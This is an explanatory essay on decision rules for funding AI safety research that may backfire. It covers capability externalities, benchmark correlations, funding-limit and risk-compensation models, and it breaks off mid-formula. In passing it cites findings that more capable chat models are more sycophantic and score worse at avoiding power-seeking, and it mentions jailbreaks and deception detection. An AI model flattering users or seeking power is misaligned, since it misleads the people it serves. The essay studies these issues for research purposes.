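# Risk-averse decision rules for projects that may worsen the risk they address

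## What is the decision problem when a safety project may raise the risk?

AI safety research is technical work on keeping AI systems under human control and making them behave as their developers intend. It aims to lower the chance that an advanced AI system causes a catastrophe, but some of it may also raise that chance. A method that makes a system easier to steer can make it more useful too, and a developer may then build on it or release it sooner. A project *backfires* when it raises the risk it aimed to lower. Whether to support a project that may backfire is partly a question about AI and partly a question in decision theory, the field that studies how to choose when the results are uncertain.

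Funders face this problem when they have to choose between projects. Suppose a foundation can pay for only one of two proposals. The first is a research project on a new training method, which could make AI systems much safer but could also produce a *capability externality*, a gain in the systems' general abilities as a side effect of safety work. The second would do less good if it worked, but it is more likely to work and has no obvious way of doing harm.

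Real funders face choices of roughly this form. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, planned in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research in 21 areas, and it ran a separate call for work on AI governance. *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), notes that a bad grant can do active damage, whereas an investor in a start-up can usually lose no more than the investment. The fund's managers worry particularly about work that speeds up AI progress, which would leave less time to prepare, and about work that makes dangerous systems look safe. They score each application from −5 to +5, which allows for grants that are worse than no grant, and approve it if the average score passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

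The same managers are willing to fund projects that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough. This is consistent with being wary of projects that may backfire, because a project that merely fails costs only its budget, while one that backfires also leaves the world in more danger.

### Value, utility and three kinds of risk aversion

Decision theorists usually compare uncertain options by their *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A *risk-neutral* chooser ranks options only by this sum. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* stresses that the option with the highest expected value may be unlikely to succeed, since a valuable enough outcome can make up for any fall in its probability.

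Laura Duffy gives a small example in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. You can either save 10 people with 99% certainty or take a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The expected values are 9.9 and 12 lives, so a risk-neutral person would take the gamble. Duffy then adds a third option, with a 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and a 1% chance of causing 1,800 deaths. Its expected value is the highest of the three, at 18 lives (36 saved minus 18 lost), but it has a 97% chance of saving nobody. Many readers will hesitate to choose it, and the rules in later sections are attempts to identify what, if anything, justifies that hesitation.

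"Value" needs a scale. Decision theorists use *utility*, a number that they assign to each consequence so that better consequences get higher numbers. If a gamble has consequences x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where u(x₁) is the utility of consequence x₁, and so on. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, holds that people ought to prefer whichever gamble has the higher total. In what follows utility simply measures how good the resulting state of the world is, so expected value and expected utility come to the same thing.

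A more cautious way to compare gambles also requires less agreement about how to weigh good outcomes against bad ones. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. For example, a lottery ticket with a 5% chance of winning £100 dominates a ticket with a 3% chance of the same prize, so we can recommend it without knowing how the buyer feels about risk. But for many pairs of options, neither dominates the other.

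Risk aversion, or departing from risk neutrality out of caution, covers at least three attitudes that Rethink Priorities distinguishes. *Outcome risk aversion* means giving extra weight to the worst states the world may end up in, whoever causes them. *Difference-making risk aversion* means giving extra weight to cases in which one's act makes no difference or does harm, compared with a default option, usually doing nothing. *Ambiguity aversion* means giving extra weight to the less favourable estimates when the probabilities are uncertain.

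A person can have any of these attitudes without the others. Someone who most fears human extinction and someone who most fears contributing to it may well disagree about the same grant, although both would call themselves cautious. Part of this distinction is standard in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats risk aversion and imprecise probabilities as separate challenges to expected utility theory, and Lara Buchak distinguishes avoiding risk from avoiding ambiguity in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*. Risk aversion about the difference one makes has had less attention. Rethink Priorities considers it common among donors but lacking in theory.

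### A running example

A single invented case is enough to compare the rules. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models catastrophe as a hazard (the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet) and notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces that hazard. The figures below are therefore invented rather than estimated from any actual project, and they don't support any conclusions about AI.

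Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the funder does nothing. The research project and the alternative project cost the same, and the funder can afford only one of them.

| Option | Lowers the risk | Changes nothing | Raises the risk | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research project | by 2 points, probability 0.6 | probability 0.2 | by 3 points, probability 0.2 | 0.6 points |
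| Alternative project | by 0.5 points, probability 0.8 | probability 0.2 | never | 0.4 points |
| Doing nothing | never | always | never | 0 |

"Points" are percentage points, so the research project lowers the risk from 10% to 8% if it succeeds and raises it to 13% if it backfires. Its expected reduction is 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points for the alternative project. The overall chance of catastrophe is therefore 9.4% with the research project and 9.6% with the alternative.

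If a future without the catastrophe has a utility of 100 and a future with it has a utility of 0, the research project has an expected value of 90.6, the alternative project 90.4 and doing nothing 90. A risk-neutral funder therefore chooses the research project. Any other two utilities would give the same ranking, as long as the catastrophe has the lower one.

Whether either project dominates the other depends on what we count as the outcome. If we count the change in risk, neither does. The research project has a better chance of reducing the risk by 2 points (60% against none), but the alternative project has a better chance of reducing it by at least half a point (80% against 60%) and of at least not increasing it (100% against 80%). If we count only whether the catastrophe happens, there are only two possible outcomes, and the research project dominates because it gives a higher overall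 chance of the good one. Much of the disagreement between risk-averse rules comes from these two ways of describing the same grant.

The example is simple, but models in actual use have a similar structure. Duffy's report compares a "risky" project against existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) with a "conservative" one whose effect is smaller in expectation but more certain in direction. Rethink Priorities has also built a software tool for comparing charitable causes, in which work against existential risk may lower the risk or accidentally raise it. For AI projects, the default settings include a nontrivial chance of raising it. The tool simulates the future many times. In many runs the project makes no difference, because the catastrophe would not have happened anyway or happens despite the project. In some runs the project saves humanity, and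 in others it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have occurred.

We can sort the running example in the same way if we assume that a success only prevents catastrophes and a backfire only causes them. The research project then has a 1.2% chance of preventing a catastrophe (0.6 × 2%), a 0.6% chance of causing one (0.2 × 3%) and a 98.2% chance of making no difference to the outcome. The alternative project has a 0.4% chance of preventing one and a 99.6% chance of making no difference. A funder may therefore be right to expect the research project to lower the risk, and still be nearly certain that the grant will not decide whether the catastrophe occurs.

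### How likely can a backfire be before the verdict changes?

Let p be the probability that a project succeeds and b the amount by which success lowers the risk. Let q be the probability that it backfires and h the amount by which a backfire raises the risk. The project is exactly as good as doing nothing when

p × b = q × h,

that is, when the chance of success times the benefit equals the chance of backfire times the harm. Above this break-even point a risk-neutral chooser prefers the project to doing nothing, and below it the chooser prefers to do nothing. The condition can also be put as a comparison of two ratios: success must be more likely than backfire by a larger factor than the factor by which the harm exceeds the benefit. In the running example success is three times as likely as backfire, and the harm is one and a half times the benefit, so the research project passes comfortably.

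However, when the money has another use, the research project must do better than the 0.4 points that the alternative project offers, not just better than doing nothing. In the next table, the chance of success stays at 0.6 while probability shifts from "no effect" to "backfire".

| Chance of backfire | Chance of no effect | Expected reduction from the research project | Risk-neutral choice |
|---|---|---|---|
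| 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 points | Research project |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 points | Research project |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 points | Research project |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 points | Alternative project |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Alternative project |

The research project is better than the alternative until its backfire probability reaches about 0.27, where both projects offer 0.4 points, and better than doing nothing until that probability reaches 0.4. These thresholds fall to 0.24 and 0.32 if any increase in the chance of backfire lowers the chance of success by the same amount, as it would if the funder had mistaken a harmful project for a helpful one. An error of four percentage points in a probability that nobody knows how to measure would then be enough to reverse the choice between the two projects. The choice also depends on the size of the harm. With the original probabilities, the research project becomes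 worse than the alternative once a backfire adds more than 4 points to the risk, and worse than doing nothing once it adds more than 6.

For a risk-neutral chooser, the possibility that a project might backfire is not enough to reject it. The project's expected value already includes the possible harm at its full weight, so rejecting the project because harm is possible would count the harm twice. A valid objection must claim that the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, or that the net benefit is less than the money could achieve elsewhere. A funder would also struggle to find projects with no possible downside. *Better difference-making views*, an essay critical of the usual forms of difference-making risk aversion, argues that projects can backfire in so many ways that a person who gives these special weight may end up generally doing nothing. In the running example, doing nothing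 leaves the risk at 10%, the highest of the three figures.

A risk-neutral funder first needs to know the *sign* of the expected effect, or whether the project lowers or raises the risk on balance. An error about size is often harmless. A funder who believes that the research project is worth 0.6 points when it is worth 0.5 still makes the right choice. But a funder who mistakes a harmful project for a helpful one pays to raise the risk, and a larger grant will probably raise it further. If the future is worth a thousand times more than we supposed, the benefit and the harm both grow a thousandfold, so a negative expected effect remains negative.

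That last step assumes that the futures a success saves and the futures a backfire destroys are equally valuable, which they may not be. Rethink Priorities points out that if projects were more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity would otherwise spread fastest through space, their expected value could be massively negative. If the futures a backfire destroys were worth just twice as much as those a success saves, the research project's expected loss would double to the equivalent of 1.2 points and cancel its entire expected gain.

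Even with every assumption fixed, it can be hard to compute whether a project's expected value is positive or negative. When Rethink Priorities ran its tool with a long future and 150,000 simulated histories, the expected value of work against existential risk was positive in some runs and negative in others, and it stabilized only after billions of simulations. More computing power can fix this instability, but it cannot determine the chance or size of a backfire, which for AI safety research depend on how its results end up in more capable systems.

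## How can safety research speed up dangerous capabilities?

Safety research can backfire most directly through a capability externality, in which a method that makes systems safer also makes them more capable. Developers have a commercial reason to adopt such a method, so systems with dangerous abilities may arrive before researchers have learned how to control them. Developers may also respond to safer systems by taking more risks, even if the systems' abilities stay the same.

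*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) illustrates the problem with three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants a higher score on some safety measure, such as how well the model detects unusual inputs. The result could be model B, which scores higher on safety but has the same general abilities, or model C, which improves on both. B and C look equally good if judged only by the safety measure, but C is also more intelligent. A more intelligent system makes fewer mistakes, but it could do more damage if someone misused it or lost control of it.

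Safety and capability are hard to separate because work on either can improve the other. Self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from data without human labels, makes models more accurate and can also make them more robust. Safety work on truthfulness can improve capability, since one way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to improve truthfulness instead through better calibration (a more realistic estimate of how likely the model is to be right) or greater honesty.

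They generally advise researchers to measure a method's effect on general capability as well as on safety, and to show that the balance between the two has improved. More cautious researchers, they say, should aim for no appreciable capability gain. They argue that many people already work on capabilities, so safety researchers can leave that work to others and use the results later. Their example of safety progress without much capability gain is anomaly detection. More accurate image classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without a substantial gain in accuracy.

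The stricter form of this advice excludes some projects that a risk-neutral funder would support, because a method that greatly reduces the danger and slightly speeds up progress may still be good on balance. The weaker form is hard to apply because safety scores and capability scores have no common unit. If a method adds five points to each, we don't know whether the risk has gone up or down.

### How researchers have assessed their own papers

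Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for authors to fill in about their own work. It asks them to explain how the work improves safety more than capability, and to describe a way in which it could hasten general capabilities or bring on existential risks. Authors then tick boxes for four warning signs:

- the work makes progress on tasks that usually belong to capability research;
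- it helps with general goals such as efficiency, reasoning, planning or doing research;
- general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how well humans do at the task;
- it improves safety by way of improving other capabilities.

Their worked examples include two papers they co-wrote. One introduced 25 text adventure games with moral labels on the player's actions. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the team changed a popular software library to generate text more efficiently, and they concede in the completed sheet that this contributes to capability research. They left the "efficiency" box empty in the list of general goals because the change was a minor part of the work and other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

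The other paper trained anomaly detectors on varied examples of unusual data. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged that anomaly detection might one day improve active learning, in which a model selects the examples it learns from. They again left the box empty because there had been little crossover between the two fields.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also assessed another team's paper on adversarial training, which makes a model robust by training it on inputs altered to fool it. The method reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs and raised the cost of training, but later research found that it could improve the overall performance of language models. The two didn't count this gain against the original paper because it was limited and came from other work.

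These answers give a funder specific routes to check, but they can't prove that a project is safe on balance. In all three cases the assessors decided for themselves that a known or possible capability effect was too minor or too remote to count. Authors who want safety funding also have a reason to judge leniently, so an admission on such a form is better evidence than a denial. The adversarial training case also shows that even an honest author can't foresee what other people will build on the work.

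### Which safety benchmarks track general capability?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, looked for evidence that depends less on researchers' opinions of their own work. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety, which they think companies do for their image and researchers do to appeal to grant-makers.

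The team first needed a single number for each model's general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and similar skills. They rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score is its result on that combination:

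capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first test and w₁ is the weight of that test, and so on. This one combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models by capabilities score and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model always has the better safety score, and −100% means it always has the worse one. The team counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

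| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
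| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, though benchmarks on the same subject often differed widely in this correlation. More capable chat models were better at recognising moral considerations and handling older kinds of misleading text, but they were no better at resisting jailbreaks and were more likely to repeat the user's opinion back. Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which safety problems will go away as models improve, and that designers of new safety benchmarks should report the correlation with capability.

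The choice of calibration metric also matters. Across the models tested, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on the same test, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. The Brier score tracks accuracy more closely because it combines calibration with a second quantity that improves when a model becomes more accurate.

### Why a correlation does not show that a project backfired

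A high correlation between capabilities and a safety benchmark score shows that more capable models tend to score better on the benchmark, but not that raising the safety score makes a model more capable, which a capability externality would require. For example, a larger model may do better on TruthfulQA because it knows more, but a method for removing misconceptions wouldn't necessarily help the model with mathematics.

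The correlations may also have causes unrelated to either effect. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, Ren and colleagues' online post about their results, pointed out that newer models are usually more capable and have usually had more safety work. The two scores could then rise together even if neither affected the other. The reader added that the biological weapons correlation could become positive if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models. A co-author of the paper agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the choice of models and tests, but defended them as a first step towards finding out which safety problems will persist as systems grow.

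The findings therefore support a different objection to some safety projects, that they may be unnecessary. If ordinary progress will solve a problem anyway, a project on that problem probably achieves little, even if it does no harm. In the running example, this would move probability from "lowers the risk" to "changes nothing". If the research project's chance of success fell from 0.6 to 0.5 and its chance of backfire stayed the same, its expected reduction would fall to 0.4 points, equal to the alternative project's.

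Later studies partly support the correlations but also show how fragile they are. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, although the correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. But in a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Some of the correlation between a safety test and a capability test may therefore arise because both are multiple-choice.

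The choice of models can have an even larger effect. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether the behaviour was unsafe. They compared models' R-Judge results with their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. For the first nine models, the ability to recognise harmless records correlated at 0.85 with MMLU scores (on a scale from −1 to 1). When the team extended the comparison to 20 models, the correlation fell to 0.16. For the same 20 models, the correlation between the benchmark's official metric and MMLU was 0.76.

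Treating safety as a single quantity may also be a mistake. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, while three factors explained 77%. A project could improve one of these factors without changing the other two.

A team could train two copies of a model, one with the safety method and one without, and give both the same capability tests. This would be better evidence of an externality than any comparison across models. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes a related check on benchmarks, in which researchers alter a model's personality traits and see whether its safety score changes while its capability score stays constant. Such experiments could detect an immediate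 capability gain, but they couldn't show whether developers would adopt the method or what they would later build with it.

### Can a correlation serve as a limit on funding?

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) nevertheless proposes using these correlations to decide which projects to fund. A matchmaker would help AI developers share computing power and data, and charge them for the danger that their faster progress creates. (Economists call a charge for harm to others a Pigouvian tax.) The fees would pay for alignment research, but only for projects whose correlation with capability is below a set limit.

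Kapelko writes ρ for the correlation, which can range from 0 to 1, and assumes that it determines how the money divides. If F is the flow of funding, then

growth in the rate of safety learning = α(1 − ρ)F,

addition to the speed of capability progress = κρF,

where α and κ stand for how efficiently money produces each effect. At ρ = 0 all the funding goes into safety, and at ρ = 1 all of it speeds up capabilities. The aim is to learn enough about safety before the leading developer reaches the point at which competition would push it to release its system. According to Kapelko's main result, no amount of funding can achieve this if ρ is at or above

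ρ_crit = τΓα / (τΓα + L\*κ).

Here τ is the time available for safety research before release, Γ measures how far the leading developer is from the release point, and L\* measures how much safety learning is still needed. The limit is therefore looser when release is far off and stricter when much safety learning remains. If τΓα and L\*κ were equal, the limit would be 0.5.

The weakest assumption is about how the money is divided. Ren and colleagues calculated correlations for benchmarks across a group of models, not for individual grants. Even if a project works on a benchmark with a correlation of 0.8, there is no reason to think that 80% of its money goes into capabilities. The result could also be arbitrary. With a limit of 0.5, a calibration project would be refused funding if it reported Brier scores but could qualify if it reported only calibration error.

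The formula also doesn't account for negative correlations, which Ren and colleagues found for sycophancy and weapons knowledge. With the sycophancy figure of about −0.67, the formula implies that the project would turn 167% of its budget into safety. Kapelko cites Ren and colleagues for the value of κ, the average capability spillover from a dollar of interpretability research, but they give no such figure, and their study explicitly excludes transparency research.

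A limit of this kind could even penalise success. Ren and colleagues hope researchers will find training techniques that make safety improve automatically as models become more capable. Such a technique would raise the correlation between safety and capability, which might make further work in the area ineligible.

Kapelko states that funding is "strictly worse than inaction" as the correlation approaches one. This follows from the equations, because at that point nearly all the money speeds up capabilities. The paper later extends the claim to any well-funded matchmaker above the critical limit, but the theorem shows only that the fund can't win the race against the leading developer. Without the fund, the world might lose by a wider margin. Elsewhere, Kapelko describes alignment funding as unconditionally positive compared with inaction. The argument does support the narrower conclusion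 that giving more money to a set of projects won't solve the problem when those projects advance capabilities more than safety.

### Two disputed cases: human feedback and interpretability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method that began partly as safety research. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. This lets people teach a system goals they would struggle to write down. However, people also prefer answers that are correct and useful, so training a model to satisfy them may make it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika raised this objection in 2022 and suggested that researchers teach models about more lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship, instead of users' preferences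 about tasks like summarising and coding.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, defended it in his essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that basic methods like RLHF are a necessary step towards solving harder alignment problems. He also thought that they had done little to speed up AI, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and because companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. In his view, holding it back might only have delayed people noticing what existing models could do, and led to more sudden progress later. ChatGPT is the obvious counterexample, since OpenAI trained it with RLHF and its popularity attracted money and competitors to the field.

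Benchmark results can't resolve this dispute. Ren and colleagues found that MT-Bench, which measures how much people would like a model's answers, correlated 78.7% with capability among chat models and 64.2% among base models, which haven't had the extra training for conversation. Some of the best base models scored higher than many chat models. These results suggest that general ability strongly affects how much people like a model's answers, but they provide little evidence about how RLHF affects general ability, and even less about how it affects investment. A method could leave every capability score unchanged and still speed up progress if it made models pleasant enough to use that companies could raise money for larger ones. The checks that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend would not detect this effect.

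Interpretability research is disputed for a similar reason. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers, partly to detect deception or hidden behaviour. But understanding how a model works may also help engineers design a better one. Kapelko notes that there is still no accepted way to tell which interpretability research favours safety, and that knowing how to detect a jailbreak may also help someone build one. This is why some researchers have questioned whether to publish all such findings.

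Interpretability research has contributed to the design of new models in at least one documented case. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models. They tested candidate designs on small artificial tasks, one of which came from interpretability research on "induction heads", the parts of a transformer that continue a pattern seen earlier in a text. Safety research can therefore contribute to capabilities, but this example doesn't show that dangerous systems will arrive any sooner, because the designers might have found another suitable test, and other designs might have progressed just as quickly.

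Tools that automate alignment research are harder to confine to safety than either of these. A system that can write code, run experiments and interpret the results can do so for any kind of AI research, and Hendrycks and Mazeika list "researching" as a general goal. Whether such a tool helps depends on who uses it and how much. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* warns that safety may receive only a small share of computing power once AI systems do much of the research, in which case the same tool would advance capabilities more than safety.

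### How much risk does a given acceleration add?

To judge whether a capability gain increases risk, we first need to know how much sooner it would make a dangerous system arrive. If another team would have published the same method six months later, the project brings the dangerous system forward by at most six months, and by less if developers are also waiting for something else, such as more computing power. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 96.5% between the computation used to train base models and their capabilities scores. This suggests that computing power is an important constraint, although it doesn't rule out a large effect from an unusually good method.

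Next, we need to know what people would have done with the lost time. Kapelko uses a simple model, taken from earlier work on AI races, in which safety researchers learn at a constant rate λ and have a time τ before release. The probability that the system is unsafe is

risk = e^(−λτ),

so it falls by the same proportion every year. Losing a short time Δτ raises the risk by about λe^(−λτ) × Δτ, and multiplying this by the damage from a catastrophe gives the expected damage.

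In the running example, we can assume that the 10% risk is what remains after ten years of safety research. Like the other figures, the ten years are invented. This assumption makes λ about 0.23 per year, and acceleration then increases the risk as follows.

| Time lost | Risk of catastrophe | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 |
| 1 month | 10.2% | 0.2 points |
| 6 months | 11.2% | 1.2 points |
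| 1 year | 12.6% | 2.6 points |
| 2 years | 15.8% | 5.8 points |

On these assumptions, the research project would have to bring the dangerous system forward by almost 14 months to cause a 3-point backfire, which few individual projects could plausibly do. If a backfire brought the system forward by only one month, the project's expected reduction would be nearly 1.2 points instead of 0.6, and the case for it would be much stronger. A funder who expects a backfire as large as 3 points should therefore be able to name either an unusually important method or a different way for the project to do harm.

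However, the running example treats success and backfire as separate outcomes, whereas a capability externality may be most likely when a project succeeds, because developers adopt methods that work. Suppose a project raises the rate of safety learning by a fraction g and shortens the available time by a fraction s. It lowers the risk only if

(1 + g)(1 − s) > 1.

A project that raised the rate of learning by 10% without making the system arrive sooner would reduce the risk from 10% to 7.9%. If the project also made the system arrive six months sooner, the risk would be 9%, and at about 11 months sooner, it would be back to 10%. By the same formula, an automated research tool that doubled the speed of both safety and capability work would not change the risk, because it would double the rate of learning but halve the time available.

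The constant rate of learning is a strong assumption. If researchers can learn most about safety by studying systems that are close to dangerous, a month with those systems may be worth more than a year now. Shortening only the early period would then do little damage, but shortening the final period could be much worse than the table suggests. Some researchers go further and argue that safety work has to advance capabilities to have the right systems to study. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can already work on many neglected safety problems, and that other people will build more capable systems anyway.

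Acceleration can also have a benefit, because an advanced AI system that was under control might help prevent other catastrophes, such as pandemics or nuclear war, and its earlier arrival would shorten humanity's exposure to them. If these dangers amounted to a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year, having the system a year earlier would reduce the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with the 2.6 points lost in the table. The other dangers would have to reach almost 3% per year before the two effects balanced. The argument for acceleration is stronger for someone who thinks further safety research would achieve little, since waiting another year would then hardly reduce the risk from AI and would still leave humanity exposed to the other dangers.

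## Can safer technology lead developers to take more risk?

A safety project can also backfire through *risk compensation*, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more dangerously. Economists call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

Later evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. Many studies, including follow-ups to Peltzman's, have found little or no compensation. The evidence for a large effect is stronger in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, which Sobel and Nesbit studied in 2007 and Pope and Tollison in 2010. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* treats partial compensation as the usual case, in which seat belts and cycle helmets still do some good, but less than they would if people behaved as before.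 Compensation is hard to observe because drivers may take years to notice that cars have become safer and to change their habits.

Even partial compensation can change a funder's choice. Suppose that in the running example developers offset a quarter of any reduction in risk by taking more risk themselves. If the research project succeeds, it then lowers the risk by 1.5 points instead of 2, but if it backfires, it still adds 3. Its expected reduction therefore falls from 0.6 points to 0.3, the same as the alternative project's, which falls from 0.4. If developers offset half of any reduction, the research project's expected reduction is zero and the alternative's is 0.2 points.

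### A model with one developer

The economist Philip Trammell has shown with a simple model how compensation can be more than complete. Other people do an amount of safety work, S. A single developer observes S and then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C, where C = 0 is the highest level of capability that carries no risk. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe. In the simplest version, the probability of survival is

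P = e^(−C/S),

so more capability makes survival less likely, and more safety work makes any given level of capability less dangerous.

The developer gives catastrophe a value of 0 and survival a value of C + k. Here k is how much better the developer considers a world without risky AI than a catastrophe. The developer therefore chooses C to maximise

e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

A small increase in C raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the first at a proportional rate of 1/S. The two rates are equal at C = S − k, which is the best choice unless S is less than k, when the best choice is C = 0. If S exceeds k, the probability of survival at the best choice is e^(−1 + k/S), which falls as S rises if k is positive.

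In the next table, k is 1. The last two columns use the same model with the added limit that the developer cannot choose a C above 3.

| Safety work (S) | Chosen C, no limit | Survival | Chosen C, limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.86 |

When S is 1, a risky system isn't worth deploying. When S rises to 2, deploying it becomes worthwhile, and survival drops to 0.61. Doubling S again would raise survival to 0.78 if the developer kept C at 1, but the developer triples C, and survival falls to 0.47. Trammell compares this to the history of flight. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

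By the developer's own measure, expected value in this model rises from 1 to 1.2 to 1.9 as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4, so taking more risk is not careless. A funder who shares the developer's values could therefore welcome safety work that makes a catastrophe more likely. For someone who cared more about avoiding catastrophe, with k at 10 instead of 1, the value of the same three outcomes would fall from 10 to 6.7 to 6.1.

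The backfire depends on several assumptions, including that k is positive. If the developer thought having no AI was as bad as a catastrophe, k would be 0 and survival would stay at 0.37 however much safety work people did. If the developer thought having no AI was worse than a catastrophe, safety work would raise survival.

For safety work to backfire, the developer must also have room to expand. With the limit of 3, safety work stops backfiring once S reaches 4, because the developer can't expand any further. Trammell suggests this may explain why compensation seems larger in NASCAR than in aviation. A racing driver can win by going slightly faster, but passengers gain little from a reckless flight.

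The model also assumes that safety work makes strong systems safer as well as weak ones. Doubling safety work S lets the developer double capability C at the same risk. A method that protected only weak systems would instead give the developer more reason to stay with a weak one. Finally, the model assumes that the developer chooses C after seeing the safety work. If the developer responds slowly, the risk is lower in the meantime.

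A developer that misjudges the danger may still take more risk in response to safety work. If it always believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses C = 2S − 1, and survival falls from 0.37 at S = 1 to 0.17 at S = 4.

Critics of the model object that developers may not be holding back much. If a developer is already going as fast as it can, safety work can't lead it to speed up, so the work has only its direct effect of reducing risk. Trammell largely accepts this for the AI systems that existed when he wrote. But he thinks developers may hold back more once systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks, and safety work could then lead them to increase their risk-taking by more.

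### How competition changes the result

A developer with rivals has another reason to turn a safety gain into performance, since a rival may do so first. In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to deploy a military technology. Each state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the chance of an accident that would hurt its rival as well as itself.

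In one worked case, one state starts ahead of the other. If the powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries it, both states can hold back while the gap between them lasts. Between about 17% and 20%, only the state that is behind holds back. Below 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have. Reducing the risk per try from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore raises the overall chance of disaster, although a much larger reduction would lower it. This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who would take the risk anyway.

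Modeling Cooperation describes a related model by Trager, Dafoe and others, in which competing companies trade safety against performance. Competition can cancel all the benefit of a safety breakthrough. But if companies are already close to the highest performance they can practically reach, safety improvements always reduce the risk, much as they do under the limit in Trammell's model. Safety research may then be most useful when developers care least about safety. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, because the model produces one only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins.

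Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the price of computing power instead of safety methods. Their model includes a "safety tax", the extra cost of making a system safe. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ):

performance p = B × Xₚ^β,

safety s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ).

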